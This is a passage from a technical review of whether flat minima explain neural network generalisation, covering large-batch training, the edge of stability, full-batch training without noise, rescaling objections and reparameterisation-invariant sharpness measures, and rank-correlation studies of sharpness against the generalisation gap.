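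Five other networks, including three of Keskar and colleagues' designs, showed the same pattern. With all three changes, large-batch training matched or beat small-batch accuracy on every network except one trained on CIFAR-100, which was 0.1 points lower.

Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that updates at the initial, large step size kept improving the final network even while the validation error stayed the same. The benefit appeared only later, when they reduced the step size. A level loss or error curve is therefore a poor sign that a network has had enough training.

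These results refute the claim that a large batch in itself makes a network generalise worse. They are little evidence about flatness, because Hoffer and colleagues did not compare the sharpness of their solutions, and their reasoning assumed that flat minima generalise better. Their model treats the weights as a particle wandering over a random landscape, where the distance from the start grows only as the logarithm of the number of updates. The number of updates needed to reach a basin of width d would then grow exponentially with d, and large-batch training does not normally run for that many. The measured distances did grow logarithmically at every batch size, but Hoffer and colleagues note that the same growth occurs in logistic regression when a straight boundary can separate the classes. The loss there is convex and has no separate basins, so logarithmic growth is weak evidence for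 the random-landscape model.

Training for 32 times as many epochs also defeats the purpose of large batches, which is to save time. Hoffer and colleagues report that Goyal and colleagues soon afterwards made training on ImageNet much faster with similar methods, raising the step size in direct proportion to the batch size. Hoffer and colleagues found that this rule worked less well on CIFAR-10.

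### How the step size limits sharpness

The step size matters for a further reason: full-batch gradient descent cannot settle where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2/α, the limit that Liang and colleagues used to define flat minima. A parabola shows where the limit comes from. If the weight is at distance e from the minimum and the curvature is h, the gradient is he, and a step of gradient descent changes the distance to

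(1 − αh)e

When h is greater than 2/α, the factor in brackets is below −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size of 0.09, the factor in the steep direction is −0.8 and training converges. With a step size of 0.11, it is −1.2, and after 20 steps the weight is 38 times as far from the minimum in that direction as it was at the start, although it still converges in the other direction.

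A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so the limit might have meant little in practice. Cohen and colleagues trained many networks by full-batch gradient descent and found that it matters a great deal. As long as the largest eigenvalue was below 2/α, it tended to rise, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. On reaching the limit it stopped rising and hovered there or just above, a state they call the edge of stability. The weights bounced from side to side in the steepest direction, and the loss went up and down from step to step but still fell in the long run. In one experiment they trained at a step size of 2/200 until the largest eigenvalue levelled off near 200, and then cut the step size to 2/300. The eigenvalue immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit. (With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops at the very end of training, because the loss curves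 less when the network makes its predictions with great confidence.)

When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG-19, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with steps so small that the limit never applied, the largest eigenvalue rose from about 6 to 2,228. They could also train it with a step size of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, in about a fiftieth as many steps. Changing only the step size can therefore take the same network, trained on the same data, through regions of very different sharpness. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that this affects generalisation, and they do not know why progressive sharpening occurs.

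Networks trained with larger steps often generalise better. Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, trained hundreds of networks by full-batch gradient descent, with only the initial weights chosen at random. All of them reached over 99.99% training accuracy, so differences in test accuracy were differences in the generalisation gap. Test accuracy hardly changed with step size below the stability limit, rose sharply when steps exceeded the limit, and fell again when they became extremely large. On the full CIFAR-10 set without augmentation, the accuracy of a VGG-19 network rose from 67.1% at a step size of 0.1 to 73.6% at 3.2, and training diverged at 6.4.

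Wang and Roberts attribute this to instability during training. As the weights swing more and more widely, the sharpest directions of the loss rotate, which lets training move into flatter regions. Networks that spent longer at large step sizes ended up flatter after the step size was reduced, and most of them generalised better. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* summarises their 2026 journal paper on this mechanism and associates flatter regions with better performance on new data.

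Wang and Roberts (2024) are more cautious about flatness as the cause. When they kept the step size fixed and varied only the initial weights, sharpness sometimes did not distinguish the better networks from the worse ones. They call this evidence preliminary. A large step size lowers sharpness, and it may improve generalisation in some other way. In that case, sharpness and test accuracy would be correlated across step sizes even if neither affected the other.

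### What gradient noise adds

Small batches also lower sharpness, as Keskar and colleagues found and Cohen and colleagues confirmed. With SGD, the largest eigenvalue typically levels off below 2/α, and lower still when the batches are smaller. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, give a formula for the level it reaches:

λ ≈ 2/α − αbσ²/(4p)

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in the sharpest direction, p is the rate at which training would otherwise raise the sharpness, and b measures how strongly swings in that direction push it back down. Near the edge of stability, the weights swing along the sharpest direction. Because of the third derivative of the loss, these swings move the weights towards lower curvature, and this effect grows with the square of their width. Gradient noise widens the swings, so the sharpness settles at a lower value.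 σ² is roughly proportional to 1/B, so halving the batch size B doubles how far the sharpness settles below 2/α if everything else stays the same. With full batches there is no noise, so the formula gives 2/α.

The limit still exists with small batches, but it applies to a different quantity. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) shows that training becomes unstable when "batch sharpness" exceeds about 2/α. Batch sharpness is the curvature of the loss on a single batch, measured along that batch's gradient and averaged over batches.

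In this mechanism, noise and step size can hold the curvature down throughout training, so the weights do not need to jump out of narrow basins, as Keskar and colleagues imagined they did. The formula is for plain SGD, so it does not apply directly to their experiments with Adam. It also concerns only sharpness, so it does not establish whether a network with lower sharpness generalises better.

### Training without noise

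If small batches generalise well because of gradient noise, full-batch training should always do worse. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. SGD with batches of 128 reached 95.7% accuracy after 300 epochs, or 117,000 updates. They then put all 50,000 images into every batch, which gives one update per epoch, and changed the training procedure one step at a time.

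| Full-batch training | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings as SGD | 300 | 75.4% |
| Longer training, with a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.4% |
| Plus gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.9% |
| Plus a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.5% |
| Same, with the penalty on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.7% |

Gradient clipping shortens a step whenever the gradient is very large, which limits the damage from the instabilities described above. With clipping, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD, so most of the earlier deficit came from failing to fit the training data. The remaining two points came from a difference in generalisation.

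The penalty that removed it comes from a mathematical analysis of SGD. To a good approximation, SGD with a small step size behaves as if it were minimising

L̂(w) + (α/4) · average over batches of ‖∇L̂_B(w)‖²

where L̂_B is the loss on one batch. Besides lowering the loss, it favours weights at which the gradient on each individual batch is small. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly. They divided the training images into fixed blocks, first of 128 and then of 32, and penalised the squared gradient on every block. Adding the same term to ordinary SGD made almost no difference (95.8%), as one would expect if SGD already has its effect.

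These runs still used random crops and flips of the images, another source of noise. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on the fixed collection. Full-batch training reached 95.1% and SGD 95.2%. Without any augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.2%, against 90.1% for SGD after they retuned its settings.

So gradient noise is not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10. A large number of updates also seems unnecessary, because the full-batch network matched SGD with 39 times fewer. Hoffer and colleagues had found one way to close the large-batch gap, but a lack of updates was not the gap's only possible cause. Training without noise took much more computation, with ten times as many passes through the data and extra gradient computations for the penalty.

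Flatness still correlated with better generalisation in this test. Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction from each solution. The loss rose more steeply around the unmodified full-batch solution than around the SGD one, and clipping and the penalty both made the full-batch solution flatter. A single random direction is a weak measure of sharpness, because Keskar and colleagues found that sharp minima are steep in only a few directions. Geiping and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks low loss throughout a neighbourhood of the weights, alongside the other changes, but found no significant gain.

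### Does SGD seek flat minima?

The penalty on batch gradients differs from a preference for flatness. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) work out the difference exactly for a deep linear network in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* Such a network multiplies its input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear steps. The labels contain random noise, so the gradients on individual batches are not zero even at a minimum of the training loss. SGD with small steps selects the minimum where these gradients are smallest on average.

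Sharpness, measured by the trace of the Hessian, depends on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, and every output counts equally. The average squared gradient also depends on these sensitivities, but each output counts in proportion to the noise in its labels. If the noise is the same size in every output and uncorrelated between outputs, the two quantities are proportional and SGD selects the flattest minimum. If some outputs are noisier than others, SGD makes those less sensitive to the weights even if the rest become more sensitive, and the resulting minimum can be much sharper than the flattest one. For example, in a very deep network whose two outputs should reproduce its two inputs, suppose the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other. Xu and colleagues' formula then gives a minimum about three times as sharp as the flattest one, or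 about 25 times as sharp if the ratio is 100.

In their experiments, small nonlinear networks, including transformers (the design behind most language models), also ended in sharper minima when the label noise was more uneven. In the linear network, sharpness stopped rising when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which confirms that gradient noise was causing the rise. They suggest that label noise is also uneven in real language data, because some words are much easier to predict than others.

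The theory holds only for small steps, and Xu and colleagues say it cannot explain the edge of stability. The preference for sharper minima might disappear at larger step sizes. The theory is therefore an argument against a general rule that SGD seeks flatness, but it does not predict what SGD will do in practical training.

Sharpness and generalisation can also be entirely unrelated in the model. All its global minima compute the same function on the training inputs. If those inputs vary in every direction, the minima also compute the same function on new inputs. SGD can then converge to a minimum 25 times as sharp as another with no effect on the test error.

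### Batch size in language models

The sharp-minima account still circulates among people who train language models. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), for example, repeats it as background. But the networks Keskar and colleagues studied in 2016 saw the same images many times, whereas a language model commonly makes a single pass through its training text. Every batch is then new to the model, so there is little opportunity to overfit. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found that small batches did not lead to better solutions in single-pass training on images and text. Their only advantage was that each step takes less computation.

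The usual concern in this setting is the critical batch size. Up to this size, doubling the batch roughly halves the steps needed to reach a given loss. Beyond it the saving is much smaller, so using the largest feasible batch can waste computation, as *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a finding by Merrill and colleagues that the critical size starts small, grows quickly during training and then levels off.

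Below the critical size, batch size hardly matters if the step size is right. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best losses differed by at most about 0.004 across batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) when the step size was tuned for each. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 124 million weights reached about the same best loss with batches of 1 and 512 text sequences, but the larger batch needed much more careful tuning. They suggest that this is because large-batch training takes fewer and longer steps, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss far away.

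Sharp directions still hinder large-batch training, but by making the loss harder to lower. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) multiplied the batch size by 16 partway through training a language model and raised the step size by the usual square-root rule. The model then had a higher loss than a copy that kept the small batches. They next used small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions, and large-batch updates in the rest. Over the next 8% of training, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the difference in loss. Doing the same with 768 random directions changed the difference by at most 3%. They argue that the right step size for a larger batch depends on the curvature and noise in each direction, so no single rule suits all of them. These measurements cover only the period just after the switch, not the final loss.

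A large-batch gap appears again when a language model is trained repeatedly on the same text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights on a fixed set of a billion tokens, tuning the step size, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. The largest model's best validation loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences (about 262,000 tokens) and 3.124 with batches of 512 (about 2.1 million tokens). This difference of 0.147 is far larger than the change of at most 0.004 in the tests above, which covered almost exactly the same range of batch sizes but used different models and training methods.

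Late in training, the model with batches of 512 had a lower training loss than the one with batches of 64 but a higher validation loss, which eventually began to rise. It therefore had a larger generalisation gap and, unlike Keskar and colleagues' networks, was overfitting in the classic sense. Min thinks the noise of small batches probably acts as regularisation. Other sources of variation can partly replace this noise. When Min recombined the documents into new sequences on every pass, the best loss fell from 3.124 to 3.064 with batches of 512, but only from 2.977 to 2.971 with batches of 64.

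Reducing the batch size further, from 64 sequences to 16, lowered the final training loss but raised the final validation loss, because the extra updates made the model overfit the repeated text.

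## Can sharpness be measured when rescaling the weights changes it?

Most of the experiments so far computed sharpness at whatever weights training reached. Other weights can give the network exactly the same outputs, and so the same training and test loss, but be far sharper. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this to make the best-known objection to the flatness account. Researchers have since proposed measures that avoid the problem, with various drawbacks.

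### Rescaling the layers

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number *a* multiplies its output by *a*. If we multiply every weight in one layer by *a* and divide every weight in the next layer by *a*, the changes cancel and every prediction stays the same.

The smallest example has two weights and computes w₂·relu(w₁x). Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with y = 1. For positive weights the squared loss, halved for convenience, is

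½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

This is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, so the minima form a curve. On the curve, the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. One eigenvalue is zero, because the loss does not change along the curve. The other is

w₁² + w₂²

The sharpness is 2 at weights (1, 1) and just over 100 at (10, 0.1). With either pair of weights, the network returns x for positive x and zero otherwise, so it generalises equally well.

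In a larger two-layer network, the same rescaling divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by a² and multiplies the second layer's block by a². Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. Measuring many eigenvalues instead of one does not avoid the problem. If the Hessian of a deep network has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, a suitable rescaling makes at least r − n of them arbitrarily large.

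Measures that search a neighbourhood for the highest loss have the same defect. If we shrink the first layer until its length equals the search radius, and enlarge the second to compensate, the neighbourhood includes a point where the first layer is zero. The network's output there is the same for every input, so the highest loss in the neighbourhood is at least that of the best constant prediction. This defect affects the measure that Keskar and colleagues used in their main experiments. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with a variant that searches only a random subspace.

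Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined the flatness of a minimum by the size of the connected region around it in which the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues prove that this region has infinite volume at every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network, provided neither layer is all zeros, so the measure cannot distinguish between these minima. In the two-weight example, the region is a strip along the curve. If the loss may rise by t, the strip has a width of 2√(2t)/w₁ in the w₂ direction. It narrows as w₁ grows, but so slowly that the stretch from w₁ = 10 to 100 has the same area as the stretch from 1 to 10. Each further tenfold increase in w₁ adds the same area again, so the total is infinite.

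Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, but it can flatten it only so far. In the example, w₁² + w₂² is never less than 2. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that in networks with one unit per layer, each connected valley of minima has a single flattest point, whose sharpness grows roughly in proportion to depth. So rescaling proves that sharp minima can generalise well, but not that the flattest ones can generalise badly. The rescaling objection therefore does not apply to the theorem of Vardhan and colleagues, which compares solutions after the most favourable rescaling.

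Training may also never stop at the strange points that the objection relies on. Full-batch gradient descent can settle at (10, 0.1) only if the step size is below about 0.02. With a larger step, it moves along the valley until it reaches a flat enough point. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) argues for the flat part of the same curve because training is more stable there, and does not address generalisation.

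Changing the way we write the weights removes even the lower limit. Weight normalisation, a common training technique, replaces a weight vector w by s·v/‖v‖, where the number s sets its length and the vector v its direction. Multiplying v by a positive number a changes no prediction but divides the curvature with respect to v by a², so every minimum can be made arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily sharp. More generally, if a smooth change of variables has derivative matrix G, the Hessian at a minimum becomes GᵀHG. Dinh and colleagues use such changes to make whichever of several minima they choose the flattest. Comparing sharpness therefore means little until we specify the coordinates. Dinh and colleagues note that input scaling raises a similar difficulty.

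### Confidence lowers curvature

With cross-entropy loss, sharpness also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose that there are two classes, and that the network gives the correct one a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is its output. The second derivative of the loss with respect to z is

p(1 − p)

This is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. A network therefore looks flatter when it assigns higher probability to training labels it already predicts correctly. Multiplying the last layer by about 3.1 is enough to take p from 0.9 to 0.999. Unlike the rescaling above, this changes the probabilities and therefore the test loss, but the classifications and accuracy stay the same.

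Larger weights also make the output more sensitive to further changes, which raises the curvature, but the effect of confidence eventually outweighs this. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) illustrates this with three weights in a chain and the loss e^(−w₁w₂w₃), which behaves much like cross-entropy when the fit is good. If all three weights equal w, the trace of the Hessian is 3w⁴e^(−w³), which falls from 1.1 at w = 1 to 0.016 at w = 2.

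The effect of confidence on sharpness suggests that discouraging overconfidence could improve a network while making its minimum sharper. In *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, Mason-Williams (2024) found that calibrated models, whose predicted probabilities match how often they are right, typically sit at sharper minima.

### Adaptive sharpness

The simplest reply to Dinh and colleagues is to let each weight move in proportion to its own size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as

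max L̂(w + δ) − L̂(w), with Σ(δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

In the two-weight example, changing the weights by fractions b and c changes their product from 1 to (1 + b)(1 + c). With ρ = 0.1, the loss can therefore rise by at most 0.011 at every point on the curve. If the weights could move a fixed distance of 0.1 instead, the loss could rise by 0.011 at (1, 1) and by about 0.5 at (10, 0.1). When ρ is small, adaptive sharpness is ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries |wᵢwⱼ|Hᵢⱼ. Rescaling doesn't change this eigenvalue, because the changes in the weights' sizes cancel the changes in the Hessian.

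This removes every symmetry that multiplies individual weights by constants. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, checked that these include the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers, although one of these rescalings is only approximate in transformers because their hidden units are not exactly ReLUs. Symmetries that mix weights remain. For example, a transformer computes its attention scores from the product of two matrices, and we can multiply one by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the other, but this generally changes the adaptive sharpness.

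Kwon and colleagues let biases, the constants added to each unit's input, move by a fixed amount, because the loss also has symmetries that shift biases instead of multiplying them. A weight of exactly zero could not move at all under the definition above, so they add a small constant to each weight's scale, which makes the invariance approximate. Keskar and colleagues searched a box of the same form, with a constant of 1. Kwon and colleagues count this box as a special case of adaptive sharpness, while Andriushchenko and colleagues think it only mitigates the rescaling problem. The second description seems better, because most weights in a large network are far smaller than 1 and the box is then almost a fixed cube.

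Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident the model's predictions are. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scaled up the weights of a linear classifier that already fitted its training data, its adaptive sharpness fell towards zero. One remedy, which they take from Tsuzuku and colleagues, is to divide the outputs for each example by their standard deviation across classes before computing the loss. The scale of the last layer then no longer affects the measurement.

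Kwon and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected loss that uses adaptive sharpness, but the bound's other term grows with the plain squared norm of the weights. In the two-weight example, the squared norm is 2 at one point and 100 at the other. Rescaling the weights can therefore change the bound even though it leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged.

### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang, Poggio and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2019. The Fisher information matrix F averages ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over inputs from the data and labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. The squared Fisher–Rao norm is

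wᵀFw

Suppose that a ReLU network has K layers and no biases. Multiplying all its weights by 1 + ε multiplies the output by (1 + ε)ᴷ, and it follows that for two classes

wᵀFw = K² · average of p(1 − p)z²

The right-hand side contains only the depth and the outputs, so any two settings of the weights that compute the same function have the same norm. But the norm doesn't measure flatness in the usual sense, because it reflects sharpness only in the direction in which all the weights grow in proportion. It also still falls as the network becomes more confident, since p(1 − p)z² drops from 0.43 at p = 0.9 to 0.05 at p = 0.999.

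### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, complain that the Fisher–Rao norm has no strong theoretical link to generalisation. They derive a measure from the generalisation gap itself. They write the network as g(Wφ(x)), where φ turns the input into features, W is the weight matrix of one chosen layer, and g is the rest of the network. Relative flatness is

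κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · Tr(Hₛₜ)

The sum runs over all pairs of rows wₛ and wₜ of W, ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is their inner product, and Hₛₜ is the block of second derivatives with respect to those two rows. Despite the name, a higher κ means a sharper minimum. If W has a single row w, κ is ‖w‖²Tr(H). Scaling the layer's weights by a factor a multiplies ‖w‖² by a² and divides Tr(H) by a², so κ stays the same.

In linear regression the Hessian does not depend on the weights, so κ is proportional to ‖w‖². Relative flatness can therefore distinguish between the perfect fits of a linear model that Zhang and colleagues discussed, which all have the same curvature. By this measure, the flattest fit is the one with the smallest weights, which weight decay also favours.

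The link to the gap starts from an identity. For any matrix A,

W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ

Changing the features by Aφ thus has the same effect as changing the weights by WA, and a network that tolerates one change tolerates the other. Petzka and colleagues then surround the features of each training example with a cloud of nearby feature values. Let M be the average loss over all the clouds, with the correct label at every point. The gap splits exactly into two parts:

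gap = [L(w) − M] + [M − L̂(w)]

The first bracket measures how poorly the clouds represent the true source of the data. The second measures feature robustness, or how much the loss rises when the features move a little. If the clouds shrink to points, M equals the training loss and the first bracket equals the whole gap. The split is therefore useful only if the clouds are wide enough to cover much of the data.

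Suppose that the network is at a minimum and the correct label is constant within each cloud. The second bracket is then at most about

δ²κ/(2m)

where m is the number of features and δ is the radius of each cloud as a fraction of the length of its feature vector. Flatness therefore controls the gap only if the training examples are representative in feature space and nearby features have the same label.

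Petzka and colleagues tested the condition on labels with artificial data from four clusters, two for each class. They drew 100 data sets of 500 points at each distance between the clusters. Relative flatness did not correlate with the generalisation gap when nearby points often had different labels, but the correlation strengthened as the clusters moved apart. The condition is reasonable for photographs but not for regression, where the correct output usually changes with the input. A change in the labels can then affect the loss in proportion to δ, while flatness contributes only in proportion to δ².

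Petzka and colleagues also prove a bound whose only assumptions about the data are that its distribution is smooth and that the labels are nearly constant around each example. With N examples and m features, the bound shrinks as N^(−2/(4+m)). Halving it takes 64 times as much data with 8 features and more than 10¹⁵ times as much with 100. They expect real data to be far more representative than this worst case.

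Relative flatness does not change when whole layers are rescaled, or when individual units are, except for the units that supply the features to the chosen layer. Petzka and colleagues remove this exception by first rescaling each feature by its spread over the training set. The choice of layer remains arbitrary, although one can add up κ over several layers. The network's confidence also still affects κ, because κ contains the Hessian of the cross-entropy.

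### A convenient substitute and its symmetry

Recent work has often replaced κ with an upper bound that is easier to compute. With several classes, the matrix P = Diag(p) − ppᵀ takes the place of p(1 − p), where p is now the list of predicted probabilities. For the last layer and one example with features h,

κ = ‖h‖² Tr(WᵀPW) ≤ ‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − Σpₖ²)

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that adding the same vector to every row of W can change the right-hand side but not κ. This shifts the outputs for all classes equally, so the probabilities stay the same. With one feature and two classes, the weights (1, −1) and (11, 9) give identical predictions, but the bound is 101 times higher for the second pair. Opazo fixes this by subtracting the average row from every row before computing the norm.

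In five image networks that Opazo trained on CIFAR-10, the original bound started out only 10–12% above the repaired one, and weight decay narrowed the difference. The original bound was therefore not badly distorted as a measurement on ordinary networks, but it behaved much worse as a training penalty. Opazo made copies of these networks with the same predictions but an original bound 100 times higher, then applied one training step to each network and its copy, using that bound as the penalty. Afterwards, some predicted probabilities differed between a network and its copy by at least 0.99. With the repaired penalty, each pair's predictions still agreed to about 13 decimal places.

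The repair removes only this symmetry, and the repaired bound can still be very loose. On small transformers trained to add numbers, it was more than 100 times κ. Opazo also shows that the original bound does not limit how much the loss on a single example can rise, because at a minimum of the average loss the slopes for individual examples average to zero but need not each be zero. In a case with three training examples, a 1% change in one input raised the loss on that example by more than 210 times the limit given by the curvature formula.

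### Soft rank

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, keep the Hessian but summarise it differently. If its eigenvalues are hᵢ and λ is the strength of the weight decay, the soft rank is

Tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹) = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ)

A direction with curvature far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with curvature far below λ adds almost nothing. The soft rank therefore roughly counts the directions that the data determine. With λ = 0.01, a minimum with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of zero has a soft rank of 1, while one with a thousand eigenvalues of 1 has a soft rank of 990.

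This measure follows from Takeuchi's estimate of the generalisation gap, which reduces to the number of weights divided by N when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Shoham and colleagues show that with weight decay, the estimate is approximately the soft rank divided by N if the model is calibrated and its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output.

They give two answers to Dinh and colleagues. First, weight decay adds ½λ‖w‖² to the training loss, so rescaling the weights changes the loss. In the two-weight example with λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1), and the second point is no longer a minimum of the total loss. Second, as λ goes to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank, which rescaling the layers cannot change. Both answers are correct, but for any λ above zero, rescaling still changes the soft rank somewhat.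 In the limit, the measure is invariant but only counts nonzero eigenvalues, so it no longer distinguishes sharp directions from slightly curved ones.

These are the values for the two settings of the same network. The entry for adaptive sharpness is the eigenvalue that determines it when ρ is small.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 2 | 2 |
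| Squared Fisher–Rao norm | 4 | 4 |
| Relative flatness of the second layer | 1 | 1 |
| Soft rank, λ = 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.9999 |

Overconfidence is a more serious problem for the soft rank. When the model is not calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by the ratio of the model's squared error to its uncertainty, 1 − Σpₖ². Suppose a two-class network gives every prediction a probability of 0.999, and is right on all the training examples but wrong on 10% of new ones. The ratio is then about 0.001 on the training data and about 100 on new data. The ratio on new data cannot be calculated from the training data, so the soft rank gives a good estimate of the gap only if the network does not give too high a probability to its wrong predictions.

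### Who chooses the geometry?

Another approach is to treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measure curvature in the smaller space of such points. Miyagawa does this with the trace of the Hessian. In the two-weight example, the only coordinate left is the product u = w₁w₂. If the correct output is y instead of 1, the loss is ½(u − y)², and its curvature is 1. If the coordinate is ln u instead, the curvature at the minimum is y². Rescaling the layers changes neither value, but the two values differ, so removing the symmetries still leaves a choice of how to measure distance, which Miyagawa's theory takes as given.

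Whether sharp or flat minima are better can depend on how distance is measured. Shoham and colleagues consider measuring the distance between two networks by how much their losses differ from example to example. In that geometry, sharper minima give a smaller expected squared distance between the trained network and the best one.

Second derivatives may also not be enough to determine how flat a minimum is. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) gives a function whose minima form a line. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2 at every point on the line, but the function's fourth-order growth makes one of these minima the flattest. The paper argues that calling a global minimum of an overparametrised ReLU network flat currently has no meaning.

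### Is flatness a stand-in for weakness?

Bennett goes further in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026). He argues that the geometry of the weights cannot cause a network to generalise, because a change of weights that affects no prediction can make the Hessian a hundred times larger. He thinks flatness predicts generalisation only because it tends to accompany a property of the learned function that he calls weakness.

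A learner has a language for describing situations, and *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) formally defines the weakness of a statement in that language as the number of complete descriptions compatible with it. A rule that excludes only what the training examples require is weaker than one that also excludes other things. The learner should choose the weakest rule that fits the examples, even if a shorter one also fits. If all tasks that the language can express are equally likely, no other criterion of this kind lets the learner learn from fewer examples.

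Weakness does not change under any reparameterisation, because it depends on what the network does. Bennett compared it with sharpness on 100 networks with the same architecture and training method. Weakness had a correlation with generalisation of 0.37 for handwritten digits and 0.38 for pictures of clothing. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.23 for the digits. These correlations are modest, and the flatness account predicts the negative sign for sharpness if generalisation here means doing well on new data.

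He also argues that sharpness cannot be a cause because its predictive power depends on the amount of data. On the digits, the effect of batch size on test accuracy shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. This does not rule out sharpness as a cause, since a cause can matter less when there is more data. Weight decay, for example, often helps most when examples are scarce.

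The argument from reparameterisation is stronger, but it applies to the raw Hessian and not to measures that rescaling leaves unchanged. Weakness depends on the learner's language. Two learners that describe the same situations in different terms can disagree about which of two rules is weaker, just as a change of coordinates can change which of two minima is flatter.

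## How well does sharpness predict the generalisation gap?

The studies of batch size compared a few networks at a time. A broader test is to train hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings and check whether the sharper ones have larger gaps. In the first large study, on small convolutional networks, sharper networks usually had larger gaps. Later studies found weak or reversed correlations when they included larger networks or mixed networks trained in different ways.

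### Rank correlation

Sharpness can differ a hundredfold between networks, so a few extreme values could dominate an ordinary correlation. Researchers therefore usually compare rankings. Take five networks (the figures are invented):

| Network | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 2 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 300 |
| Gap (points) | 8 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 14 |

Five networks make ten pairs. In eight of them the sharper network has the larger gap, and in two (A with B, and C with D) it has the smaller one. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total:

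τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6

Kendall's τ is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the share of pairs that agree is (1 + τ)/2, here 80%. Lowering E's sharpness from 300 to 30 would not change τ, because E would still be the sharpest.

Some papers report Spearman's rank correlation instead, which is the ordinary correlation between the ranks. It is 0.8 for these five networks, so a Spearman figure can look better than a Kendall figure for the same data.

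### 2,187 small networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, chose seven training settings: batch size, step size, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout (switching off random units during training). They gave each setting three values and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, which makes 3⁷ or 2,187 networks. Training stopped when the cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01. They left out data augmentation because augmented networks often could not reach that loss. With repeats and a second data set of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks and compared over 40 measures with the gap. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

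| Measure | τ, all networks | Average τ, one setting varied |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Bound from worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound from the layers' largest singular values | −0.54 | −0.43 |

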